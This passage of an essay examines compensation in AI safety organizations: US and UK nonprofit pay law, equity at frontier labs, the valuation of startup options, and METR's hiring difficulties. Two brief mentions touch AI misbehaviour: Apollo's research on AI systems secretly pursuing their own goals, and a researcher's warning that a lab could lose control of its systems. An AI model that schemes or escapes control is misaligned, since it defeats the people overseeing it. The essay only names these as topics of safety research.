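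Pay based on revenue comes closer to ownership. A nonprofit that sells evaluations could give the head of that work 5% of the fees, up to $150,000 a year. The law doesn't prohibit this, but it offers little guidance. The Code of Federal Regulations has a heading for benefits that depend on an organization's revenues, but the Treasury wrote only "[Reserved]" under it, so the ordinary test of reasonableness applies. A cap helps to meet that test. Someone whose pay depends mainly on revenue from work they control is also more likely to count as influential under section 4958. An uncapped percentage of profits would be much riskier, because it looks like the distribution of earnings that the nondistribution constraint forbids. Revenue-based pay would also give the evaluator the same reason to please a paying lab that stock options would.

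The closest substitute is real equity in a for-profit subsidiary. A charity can own a company, and that company can grant options like any other, much as OpenAI's capped-profit company gave its staff a stake under a nonprofit parent. Three limits apply:

- **The charity must get fair value for what it puts in.** The Congressional Research Service cites a hospital whose sale to its own board members for far less than it was worth counted as inurement. Cheap software or research data would raise the same problem, which is why Apollo's company had to buy its intellectual property from the nonprofit.
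- **Pay from the subsidiary counts.** In judging whether an influential person's pay is reasonable, the IRS includes benefits from companies that the charity controls. Section 4960 does so too, according to the amended text in PolicyRisk's *Tax on Excess Tax-exempt Organization Executive Compensation*. A researcher who worked for the charity in 2026 and then moved to its subsidiary would still count, so a large option gain that the law treats as wages could bring a tax bill years later. Someone who had only ever worked for the subsidiary would not count.
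- **The shares represent only the subsidiary.** If it sells monitoring software while the charity does the basic research, the researchers' options depend on software sales. To give them a stake in their own work, the charity has to move that work into the company, and by then it has largely become a safety company.

A charity could also pay staff in donated shares, including shares in an AI lab if the lab's transfer restrictions allowed it. The shares would count as pay at their market value. This would give researchers equity without the charity changing its legal form, but researchers paid in a lab's shares would have a stake in the success of a lab they may have to judge.

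### Differences in the United Kingdom

Several safety organizations work in London, where the basic rules are similar. Charities there are usually companies limited by guarantee or charitable incorporated organisations, and neither form has shares to give staff. UK law sets no maximum salary and has no direct equivalent of the taxes in sections 4958 and 4960, but trustees must be able to justify pay as in the charity's interests.

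The rules are stricter for founders. A US charity can pay a chief executive who also sits on its board, but trustees in England and Wales normally serve unpaid unless the charity's constitution, a statute or the Charity Commission permits payment. A founder there who wants a salary therefore often has to give up a vote on the board. Founders can instead form a community interest company, which isn't a charity but may issue shares. It can pay out only about a third of its profits as dividends and must keep its remaining assets for the community, so its shares offer little of the potential gain that draws people to startups.

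### Law, donors and custom

In the discussion under Carol's essay, Austin asked whether the founder of a charity that spends $100 million a year could draw a proportionally larger salary, and whether the obstacle would be the law or Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety. The law would allow the founder to earn as much as the heads of comparable organizations, including companies. The Longview grantmaker similarly replied that what counts as reasonable pay should grow with the charity. But the founder could not legally take a percentage of the charity's value, however much of it they had created, or sell the charity and keep the proceeds.

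The law is looser still for an ordinary researcher. A nonprofit can offer $500,000 or $800,000 without owing any special tax if it can show what AI companies pay for the same job, and section 4958 probably won't apply to the researcher at all. METR already pays well above what most charities do. A nonprofit that offers its engineers $180,000 is usually limited by its budget or its board rather than by the law.

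Boards have reasons to be careful about high pay. Their members may face a personal tax if they approve too much for an executive, and they gain nothing if the executive stays. US charities' annual tax returns are public and list the pay of leaders and the highest-paid staff, so journalists and unhappy donors can look it up. Large British charities publish how many employees earn more than £60,000. Both the policy researchers and donors who read the budget closely may ask why one engineer costs as much as four policy researchers. Carol and Austin describe a nonprofit culture of "sacrifice, care, deep thought, and research", and someone who took a pay cut to join it may resent a colleague who didn't.

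These pressures are strong, but a funder can change most of them by telling a grantee that it will fund market salaries and by paying for the salary survey. Carol and Austin are right that companies can pay market rates with less scrutiny. But the legal scrutiny falls mainly on founders and executives, while the hiring argument is mostly about researchers.

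## How much of the pay gap a safety company's equity can close

Nonprofits can match the salaries at frontier labs, as METR says it does, but not the equity, which averages roughly $0.8 million to $1.5 million per employee per year at OpenAI and Anthropic. A small safety company can offer its own shares, but for an ordinary engineer their expected value probably covers only a few percent of that gap. The shares are worth much more to people who join very early, and a company that has already become valuable can offer much more to everyone.

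### What frontier labs pay in equity

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, cites the Wall Street Journal for this average and adds that stock pay equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue. The Journal used Equilar data and found that the average was 34 times that of 18 other large tech companies in the year they went public, according to NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*.

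NCEO, a research group on employee ownership, warns that an average can hide a wide spread. A few very highly paid people raise OpenAI's average. In July 2025, *What OpenAI Researcher Salaries Tell Us About The AI Talent Battle* (Konrad, 2025) reported that top researchers could get more than $10 million a year for switching labs. Ordinary researchers get much less. A partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune that research scientists at a Series D startup, which has already raised several large rounds, might receive grants of $2 million to $4 million. If those vest over four years, they are worth $500,000 to $1 million a year, which is below OpenAI's average for all staff.

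The $1.5 million is also an accounting cost, which can differ greatly from what employees end up with. A company generally values a stock grant on the day it is made and spreads that cost over the vesting period, whatever happens to the share price later. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion. An employee who received $1 million of stock at the earlier valuation would have had about $8 million at the listing, less some dilution, but the accounts would still show a cost of $1 million.

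Anthropic's pre-listing filings allow a rough estimate of its stock pay. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's figures, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its adjusted profit, which leaves out stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions, was 15% of revenue, or $2.54 billion. The two results differ by $3.1 billion. About $2 billion of that was for matching donations, so stock pay was at most about $1.1 billion. With some 5,300 employees, this comes to about $208,000 each for the quarter, or $830,000 a year.

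Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives total employee pay for the same three months, which works out to an average of $106,920 per employee per month, or $1.28 million a year. That total almost certainly includes stock, because few companies pay all their staff that much in cash. If it does, about two-thirds was equity, and the remaining $450,000 or so a year was cash and benefits. The commenter on Scholl's post, quoted earlier, guessed the same proportion for mid-level engineers at the large labs.

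The real figure for equity may be higher. Many private companies grant restricted stock units, which give employees free shares if they stay long enough and the company lists or is sold. Under US accounting rules, a company doesn't record the cost of these units until the listing or sale happens. If Anthropic's units depended on a listing or sale, much of their cost would have appeared only after the listing.

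### The fortunes from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 19, 2026. Its final prospectus listed options on 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for 1.03 billion more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts their combined worth at $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. Option holders would pay an average of $2.91 a share.

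Few employees hold close to the average of $43.9 million. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 early ones had more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the number of early hires above $100 million at 400 or more. If a little over half the staff have more than $10 million, the median employee has about $10 million, roughly a quarter of the average. Former employees may also own some of the options, in which case dividing the whole pool by the current staff overstates the average.

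These fortunes are a poor guide to what a safety organization has to compete with when it recruits someone new. They came from grants made when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value. Someone who joins Anthropic now gets shares at the market price, and those shares would grow tenfold only if the company reached a value of $15 trillion, about three times Apple's.

Unvested shares matter much more when the recruit already works at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, the holders of Anthropic's 1.03 billion restricted stock units had not yet worked long enough to earn them. At $83 a share, those units were worth $85 billion, or an average of $16 million per employee. People who leave before their units vest normally lose them, and no small company can replace $16 million with its own options.

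### What METR pays

METR is the best nonprofit for this comparison because it competes directly with the labs for researchers and publishes its salaries. Its job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with much higher pay possible for exceptional people. Another posting, *Member of Technical Staff* (March 2026), offered $285,548 to $503,116. METR offered still more for a cyberforensics specialist to investigate incidents from inside the labs. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on that posting, quotes a range of $402,048 to $578,583.

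METR's *Careers* page describes the organization's base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". It also lists a generous retirement match, free lunch and dinner, and 21 weeks of parental leave, but no equity. METR's president, Chris Painter, said in an August 2026 Business Insider report that pay at METR is close to pay at the AI companies but comes without stock, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

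METR's claim about base pay seems to be true. Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, paid three technical staff $450,000 and a fourth $500,000 in early 2025, before bonuses and equity. Entrepreneur's *This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec* takes these salaries from federal visa filings, which are better evidence than a job advertisement because they cover people the company hired. Fore found that salaries for many roles at OpenAI start at a little over $200,000. Anthropic's $450,000 per employee in cash and benefits is also within METR's range, though it covers all staff, not just researchers.

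So the remaining gap is nearly all equity. A researcher who earns $450,000 at METR might get the same salary at OpenAI plus the company's average of $1.5 million a year in stock. METR would then be paying 23% of OpenAI's total. If a lab offered the same salary and $500,000 a year in stock, METR would be paying 47% of the lab's total. The $500,000 figure is close to what the commenter's estimate implies for mid-level engineers, and it is the bottom of the range for a Series D grant.

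Donors could fill the gap with cash. METR had 35 people in the summer of 2026, so paying each an extra $1.5 million would cost $52.5 million a year, before the excise tax on nonprofit pay above $1 million. An extra $500,000 each would cost $17.5 million a year, and most salaries would stay below the tax threshold. A safety company hopes to fill the gap with shares instead, which cost it no cash. Whether that works depends on how much the shares are worth to employees.

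### How to value a grant

A rough formula for the value of a startup option grant is:

V = p × (s × k × E − X) − D

- s is the share of the company that the options cover.
- k is the fraction of that stake left after dilution.
- E is the exit value, meaning what the whole company is worth when employees can finally sell.
- X is the total purchase price of the shares.
- p is the probability of reaching that exit.
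- D is a discount for risk and for having to wait.

The purchase price is inside the parentheses because an employee can decline to buy if the company fails. A fuller calculation would weight many possible exits by their probabilities, but one success and one failure are enough to show the rough amounts, since most of the value of startup options comes from a few very good outcomes. Walker (2025) runs the research team at Carta and sees data from thousands of startups. *Startup Equity Is Not Cash and AI Bubble Makes It Worse* reports that the most common outcome for equity in a Series A company, one that has raised its first large round after the seed, is $0.

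Employees can get little even when someone buys the company, because investors usually hold preferred stock with a liquidation preference. This entitles them to recover their investment before common stockholders, including employees, get anything.

Suppose that investors have put $60 million into a company and own half of it, and a buyer pays $80 million. With an ordinary preference, the investors can take either their $60 million back or half the price, $40 million. They take the $60 million, and everyone else shares the remaining $20 million. An engineer whose options cover 0.25% of all the shares has 0.5% of the common stock, so those shares would bring $100,000. If the options cost $200,000 to exercise, they are worthless. Some investors hold "participating" preferred stock, which would let them take back their $60 million and then half of the remaining $20 million. The engineer's shares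 would then bring $50,000.

The preference stops mattering once the investors would make more by taking their percentage, which in this case happens when the company sells for more than $120 million. It therefore makes little difference to employees' shares in a very large sale, but it can leave those shares worth nothing in a modest one. Walker suggests that candidates ask how much the company must sell for before common stock makes a profit, and warns that the recruiter may not know.

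### Why shares are worth less to employees than to investors

If a company fails, its engineers lose their salary and the value of their shares together, while a venture fund owns pieces of dozens of companies and can absorb the failure of most of them. *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (2002), by the economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy, estimates how much guaranteed cash an executive would accept in place of an option. For a cautious executive with much of their wealth already tied to the company, that amount is well below the option's cost to shareholders, which is roughly what a diversified outside investor would pay for it.

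The same method works for an engineer with $500,000 in savings and a 10% chance of making $1 million from options. The expected gain is $100,000. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person (logarithmic utility). On that assumption, the engineer would trade the options for a guaranteed $58,000. A more cautious engineer, with a relative risk aversion of 2, would take $36,000.

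People in AI safety may be less cautious than this. Someone who plans to donate most of the money has reason to care mainly about the expected amount, because the tenth million given to a large cause does nearly as much good as the first. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But an engineer who wants the money for a house and a pension should still apply most of the discount.

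If employees value shares less than investors do, a company may do better to sell the shares to investors and pay its staff market salaries with the proceeds, as the programmer Jeff Kaufman proposed in *Startup Equity* (2017). Kaufman accepted that shares motivate people in a team of five, but thought that in a company of 50 each person's work has too little effect on the share price for shares to motivate them. He suspected that stock options persist partly because employees don't understand what the options are worth.

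Kaufman's proposal suits a safety company that can easily raise money. Selling 0.5% of the company at a $40 million valuation brings in $200,000, enough to raise one engineer's salary by $50,000 a year for four years. Most engineers should prefer the raise to options on the same 0.5%, unless they are more optimistic about the company than its investors are. Some will be, since people tend to join startups they believe in. But a researcher who expects AI safety to become an enormous market probably expects the market for AI itself to be even larger, and would value the lab's shares highly too.

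### A 0.5% grant at a $40 million company

A safety company that has just raised a seed round at a $40 million valuation might offer an engineer options on 0.5% of the company, vesting over four years. The options would have a face value of $200,000, or $50,000 a year. This would be a generous grant. The sample offer in Walker's article, from a company valued at $60 million, covers 0.054% of the company and has a face value of $32,400.

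Three more funding rounds that each sell 20% of the company would cut the engineer's stake by about half, to 0.25%, before the engineer can sell. The engineer has turned down a lab offer with $1.5 million a year in equity, or $6 million over the same four years. For the stake to match that, the company must be worth $2.4 billion, 60 times its value when the engineer joined. If the company has a 10% chance of success, it must be worth $24 billion when it succeeds for the stake's expected value to reach $6 million.

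If the lab offered $500,000 a year, or $2 million over four years, a 0.25% stake would match it only if the company reached a value of $800 million, or $8 billion if its chance of success were 10%. The engineer must also pay up to $200,000 for the shares, which raises each required valuation by up to $80 million. The increase may be smaller, since appraisers usually value common stock below the price that investors pay.

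The table shows how much of the gap the grant closes at other exit values. It subtracts the full purchase price but makes no deduction for risk or waiting.

| Exit value | Gain per year if the company gets there | Expected gain per year at a 10% chance | Share of a $1.5 million gap | Share of a $500,000 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $75,000 | $7,500 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| $800 million | $450,000 | $45,000 | 3% | 9% |
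| $2.4 billion | $1.45 million | $145,000 | 10% | 29% |
| $8 billion | $4.95 million | $495,000 | 33% | 99% |
| $24 billion | $14.95 million | $1.495 million | 100% | 299% |

The last row looks much too good because it leaves out risk. At $24 billion the engineer's stake is worth $60 million, and a 10% chance of that has the same expected value as $6 million of lab stock, but hardly anyone would value the two equally. With logarithmic utility and $500,000 in savings, the engineer would trade the 10% chance for about $308,000. Counting future earnings as wealth would raise that figure considerably, but not to anywhere near $6 million.

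The 10% is only a guess, but the two offers can be compared without it. The investors who valued the company at $40 million had already considered its chances, so 0.5% was worth about $200,000 to them. The lab's $6 million is 30 times as much, so to prefer the options on financial grounds, the engineer has to believe that the investors undervalued the company by a factor of 30. If the lab stock is worth $2 million instead, the factor is 10.

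The company could offer a larger stake instead. At a $40 million valuation, matching OpenAI's $6 million average would take 15% of the company, which is a co-founder's share. The median seed-stage pool for all employees is 12.1%, according to Carta, so the company couldn't match that average for even one engineer. It could match $500,000 a year for two engineers by giving each of them 5%, but that would leave 2.1% for everyone else. If each employee got 0.5%, the whole pool would cover 24 people. A young safety company can therefore compete with a lab's equity for its founders and perhaps one or two senior hires, but not for a research team.

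### What successful companies have reached

Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside AI models, is one of the clearest commercial successes among safety companies. In February 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If an engineer had joined a similar company when it was valued at $40 million, with options on 0.5%, and lost half the stake to dilution, the remaining 0.25% would be worth $3.1 million at Goodfire's valuation. After subtracting the price of buying the shares, that is about $730,000 a year over four years, which is more than $500,000 a year in lab equity and about half of OpenAI's average.

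Dilution by half may be too pessimistic for a company that has raised money only a few times. If dilution had been 30%, the engineer's stake would be worth $4.4 million on paper. But the $1.25 billion valuation is based on the price investors paid for preferred stock, and an employee's common stock is worth somewhat less and is much harder to sell. The calculation also starts from a company known to have done well. In 2024, an engineer choosing among several safety startups couldn't have known which of them would reach a billion-dollar valuation.

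A company of Goodfire's size can offer later recruits much more than a seed-stage company can. At a valuation of $1.25 billion, $6 million is just under 0.5% of the shares. A 12% employee share pool would be worth $150 million if none of it had been granted, enough for 25 grants of $6 million or 75 of $2 million, though in practice early employees will have taken much of it. The hiring argument is still much stronger for the few safety companies that investors already value at a billion dollars than for a nonprofit deciding whether to become a company.

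AI valuations can also rise quickly. Thinking Machines Lab was valued at $10 billion within months of its founding, before it had launched a product. An engineer who thinks investors will treat a safety company the same way could reasonably expect a better chance of a large exit than at a typical startup. But Walker advises asking people who joined fast-growing startups in 2021 how much of their equity they ever turned into cash.

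Anthropic has passed every threshold in the example. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and its first investors put in $124 million for research into reliable and steerable AI systems, according to Sacra. It is a public benefit corporation, the form Apollo and Luthien have chosen, and its equity has still created some of the largest employee fortunes in history. But it reached a $1.5 trillion valuation by selling frontier models, which most safety organizations do not want to build.

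A company that sells safety evaluations has a much smaller market. If investors value a company at ten times its annual revenue, it needs $80 million of sales a year to be worth $800 million and $2.4 billion to be worth $24 billion. Only a handful of frontier labs could buy evaluations of frontier models. Apollo's product team is building monitoring software for coding agents, which it could sell to every company that uses such agents. Shares in safety companies that sell software to many customers are therefore the most likely to become valuable, and a specialist evaluator has less to offer the same recruit.

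### Lab equity is risky too

Lab shares can also lose value. Shortly before the listing, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss. Its revenue grew 47% that quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. According to Sacra, it has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly over many years, against $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit. It will owe the $895 billion even if demand for AI falls short. Its five largest customers supply a quarter of its revenue.

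Investors don't agree on what the shares are worth, either. On November 10, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Nine days later the shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Shares this volatile can also lose half their value in a bad year.

Even then, the holder of a restricted stock unit would do better than most holders of startup options. If the share price halves, a grant worth $1.5 million a year still pays $750,000, while an option granted at the old price pays nothing. The lab's employees can also sell their stock. Anthropic let current and former staff sell $5 billion to $6 billion of it in February 2026, nine months before the company listed. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35% after the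 company reports its 2026 results. They can put the proceeds in an index fund and depend less on their employer, which removes much of the discount that Hall and Murphy described.

A researcher who thinks lab shares are in a bubble has good reason to discount the lab's offer, but little reason to prefer a safety startup's shares. The startup probably sells to the labs or to companies that use their models, and raises money from the same kinds of investors. If AI valuations collapsed, the lab's shares might lose most of their value, but the startup might not survive. METR's $450,000 in cash would be safer than either.

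## What pay does to who joins and who stays

METR's lack of equity matters to the hiring argument only if it deters people from joining. METR is a good test because it pays salaries close to the labs', grants no shares and wants to grow to several times its present size. It has also changed its account of what holds it back within about a year.

### METR's shortage of people

METR appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, judging by a reply to the undated post. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, said the main obstacle to doing more research was finding excellent researchers and engineers. She said recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising", especially because AI companies were raising their pay so fast.

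By August 2026, Barnes no longer gave the second half of that explanation. According to 金融界's summary of her interview with Business Insider, she said METR could now raise the money it needed and was limited instead by the supply of capable people.

METR secured new commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, though it was open to them in 2025. In 2024 METR advertised a research scientist post at $158,000 to $365,000, and by 2026 the bottom of the range for a similar post was more than 50% higher.

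METR got the money and raised its salaries, but it still can't find enough people at the pay it offers. Its total pay is perhaps a quarter to a half of what a lab would give the same researcher, so higher pay might still attract more people. Barnes's second statement is therefore compatible with equity mattering a great deal to hiring.

METR could have tested this with cash. Paying each of ten new researchers an extra $500,000 a year would cost $5 million a year, or 7% of the $71 million in new commitments. The same raise for all 35 staff would use up that money in about four years, and matching OpenAI's average equity for all of them would use it up in 16 months. METR may already pay a few exceptional researchers this much, but donors gave the money for particular projects, and paying ten newcomers twice as much as their colleagues would probably cause trouble.

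Barnes's statement also doesn't show that cash is a poor substitute for shares, because METR offers less pay than the labs do. Most employees prefer a dollar of cash to a dollar of their employer's stock, for the reasons Hall and Murphy gave.

Her statement counts more heavily against METR itself becoming a company. Shares have value only if investors expect profits, and METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its only income apart from donations is a small contract with the European AI Office. To make its shares valuable, METR would have to charge the labs or sell something else, and at least one recent recruit joined because METR is independent of the labs.

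There may also be a shortage of experienced people that no pay package would fix quickly. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people. METR doesn't seem to lack applicants. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions "strong interest from candidates" and hires from top PhD programs. METR probably lacks people who can already run an investigation inside a lab, and there may be only a few hundred of them in the world. If METR offered them more pay, some would come from labs and others from Apollo, Redwood Research or the AI Security Institute. Hiring from those three organizations would help METR without adding anyone to the field.

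METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more lab employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation, even though METR has no stock to give them. On this view, people at the labs hesitate partly because they doubt that an outside evaluator's findings will change anything. Painter has an interest in regulation, since METR could end up doing the outside audits that one bill before Congress would require, but he also talks to the job candidates.

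### Public moves in both directions

Several researchers left frontier labs in August and September 2026 and publicly explained why. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton wanted to show that independent checks are possible, and didn't mention pay in the essay.

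Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time, warning that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported. By November, METR listed both of them among its 27 technical staff.

The same list includes Ryan Greenblatt, previously the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Redwood lost an experienced researcher to METR, but his move is weak evidence about the effect of equity because neither employer has any to grant.

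The clearest case of someone giving up shares is Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety that September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Vesting is supposed to stop employees from leaving before they receive their shares, but it did not stop Coxon, even though the company was about to list at $1.5 trillion.

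Others have chosen governments and nonprofits for longer. *Reflections on AISI* is by a researcher who left DeepMind to become a research director at Britain's AI Security Institute, which can't grant shares. After two years, the researcher calls this a favorite job but is leaving for family reasons, and plans to start a nonprofit for alignment research. The researcher is experienced and could probably attract investors, but in 2026 has still chosen a legal form that doesn't offer equity.

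People also move to the labs. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. Carlsmith gave the good the work might do as the main reason. Lab employees who leave for nonprofits give much the same reason, so stated motives don't distinguish the two groups very well.

These cases show that some people leave despite their equity, but not how many stay because of it. Suppose METR makes offers to 20 lab researchers and four accept. If 12 of the other 16 stayed for their unvested shares, equity is the main obstacle to METR's growth, but if only one did, it hardly matters. The public would see the same four resignation essays in both cases, because people who stay at a lab for the money rarely write about it. METR could settle much of this by asking everyone who turns it down what offer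 they would have accepted, and publishing the totals.

The essays are also better evidence about some motives than others. Benton almost certainly took a large pay cut, so pay can't be the reason for the move. But a researcher who already has plenty of vested stock gives up less by leaving than one who has none, and Benton and Engels don't say how much they had.

This could help the nonprofits. Many of Anthropic's employees are now rich on paper and will soon be able to sell much of their stock. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to work at METR for $450,000, or for nothing. If people who would rather work elsewhere have been staying at the labs for the pay, some of them should leave in 2027, once they can sell. If few leave, the rest are staying either for their unvested shares or because they like their jobs.

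### Apollo after its conversion

Apollo should offer a useful contrast with METR because it is an evaluator that can now grant shares. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* reports that the company opened a San Francisco office in 2026 and is hiring for many roles in its monitoring product and its research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own). The page does not include headcount, salaries or option terms.

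Even a good headcount would be hard to interpret, because Apollo became a company, raised money from investors, launched a product and opened an office in San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, all in the same year. Any of these changes could bring in more applicants. For example, an engineer unwilling to move to London might join the San Francisco office for the same salary, even without stock options.

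A better comparison would hold the job and the city fixed. If Apollo kept records of its London job offers, it could compare how many candidates accepted before and after January 2026. It could also ask the new recruits how much extra salary they would take in exchange for their options. An engineer who would trade options with a face value of $200,000 for a raise of $5,000 a year didn't join because of the options.

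### What people will give up for a mission

Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied workers who accept less money for work they believe in. In *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World* (1989), Anne Preston proposed that these workers donate part of their labor. She compared American managers and professionals with similar characteristics and found that those at nonprofits earned roughly a fifth less than those at companies. Laura Leete later compared people in more narrowly defined jobs and industries, using the much larger 1990 census, and found no general gap. So some of the gap Preston found may reflect the kinds of work nonprofits do.

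Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is closer to the case of AI researchers. Stern asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all the job offers they had received, including those they turned down. This let him compare offers made to the same person, so the results weren't skewed by better scientists getting better offers. Employers that let their scientists publish offered about a quarter less pay than employers that didn't.

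METR needs people to accept a far larger discount than 20 or 25%. Some will, as Benton and Engels presumably did. But if ordinary scientists give up about a quarter of their pay for something they value, a nonprofit that asks for more than half should expect to hire from a small and unusually committed group. This is the best economic argument for closing at least part of the pay gap.

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak worked out what such commitment is worth to an employer in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In a simple version of their model, a worker chooses how hard to work, and effort e is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus b and a personal satisfaction θ, which is zero for someone who doesn't care about the mission. The worker does best by choosing

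e = b + θ

so satisfaction does the same job as money. An employer that gains π from success, and has no rival to worry about, makes the most by offering a bonus of (π − θ)/2.

Suppose success is worth 0.8 units to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. One who does care, with a θ of 0.4, gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time. Matching people to missions they share is so valuable because the employer gets more frequent success while paying a smaller bonus.

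Suppose a rival lab's offer is good enough that both workers would leave unless b + θ is at least 0.8. The believer's bonus then has to double, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the other worker now needs a bonus of 0.8, which is everything the employer gains from success. A mission-driven employer can therefore survive competition that would ruin an ordinary one, but it still has to raise bonuses in response, even when it hires only believers.

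The model also explains why safety organizations have more trouble than most charities attracting and keeping staff. θ depends on the match between a worker and a particular employer. A nurse who left a hospital for an investment bank would probably no longer feel that she was saving lives, but many safety researchers feel that they can still pursue their mission at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of researchers' worries about safety, citing Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic over such worries. If a researcher finds safety work as satisfying at a lab as at a nonprofit, θ cancels out and the researcher chooses the lab for its higher pay.

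The departures of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's pay had not fallen when Benton and Coxon left, and its shares were about to make many of their colleagues rich. They said their view of whether they should be there had changed. A safety organization may therefore gain more lab researchers from a year that damages the labs' reputations than from offering stock options.

### Optimists and people who stay

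Companies rarely need stock options to make ordinary employees work harder, and options are a poor way to do it. If an engineer who owns 0.25% of a company creates an extra $100,000 of value, the engineer's shares rise by only $250. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005), Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer used data on grants to middle managers to check whether the size of the grants made sense under each of several explanations. They rejected the explanation that firms grant options to make employees work harder. The grants were consistent with attracting employees who are optimistic about the firm and with keeping employees from leaving.

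Attracting optimists saves the firm money. If investors would pay $50,000 for a set of options and an enthusiastic engineer values them at $80,000, the firm can offer the options in place of $80,000 in salary. A pessimist would turn the offer down. The firm saves money only if the engineer's optimism outweighs how much they discount the options for risk, and that discount is large for someone with modest savings.

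People who are optimistic about sales are good hires for a company that sells monitoring software, because they will probably care about customers and want to ship the product. It's less obvious that a group of evaluators or basic researchers should select for that optimism.

Some safety researchers will also value options less than an ordinary engineer would, because they expect AI to change the world very soon. Benton thinks that AI agents smarter than any human could exist within a couple of years. Startup shares often take longer than that to turn into cash. Anyone who sees a serious chance that a catastrophe will come first, or that money will matter much less by the 2030s, has reason to discount a payoff in that decade. This is much less of a problem for lab shares that trade on the stock market.

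The case for using options to keep people is stronger. Oyer pointed out in an earlier paper that a firm's share price often rises at the same time as its rivals' offers. When an industry booms, employees get better outside offers, but their unvested options are worth more too, so the firm doesn't have to renegotiate everyone's pay. A retention bonus fixed in dollars doesn't adjust, so the $1.2 million award that a nonprofit might have promised a researcher in 2024 would have looked much less impressive by 2026. A safety company whose value rises with the AI boom has some automatic protection against rivals' offers, although its options would have to be worth far more than $50,000 a year to compete with Anthropic's.

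But large stakes don't guarantee that people stay. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the well-funded Thinking Machines Lab within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She said the role was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused one. Days later, news came that she was returning to OpenAI. Co-founders usually own far more of a company than any engineer. If shares couldn't keep four of them, a safety company shouldn't count on options on 0.5% of its shares to keep its staff.

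### Three field experiments

Higher pay could attract more applicants and still do harm if the extra applicants care less about the work. Three large experiments have tested this by varying what job advertisements offered. Their results differed, and none involved shares or AI researchers.

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested the effect of pay when Mexico's federal government was hiring people to work on development in some of the country's poorest municipalities. They randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites to advertise a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013) reports that the higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on tests of intelligence and personality and were at least as inclined toward public service. People were also more likely to accept a job at the higher salary. The paper estimates that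 10% more pay would bring roughly 20% more workers.

This suggests that good pay need not drive away people who care, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to raise METR's salaries. The 20% figure is much less useful. The experiment tested a pay difference of only a third, which is too small to show whether METR could attract four times as many researchers by doubling its pay, as the figure would imply if taken literally. Mexico also had far more people who could do the job than posts to fill, while METR may be trying to hire from a few hundred people.

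Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) found that advertising higher pay for a job in Uganda made the most public-spirited candidates less likely to apply. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting health promoters for a new position across 315 villages. Promoters' earnings would vary, so Deserranno could honestly advertise a low, middle or high figure from the range BRAC expected. The higher figures brought more applicants and filled more vacancies, but people who saw them thought the job would do less for the community. Public-spirited promoters stayed longer and performed better.

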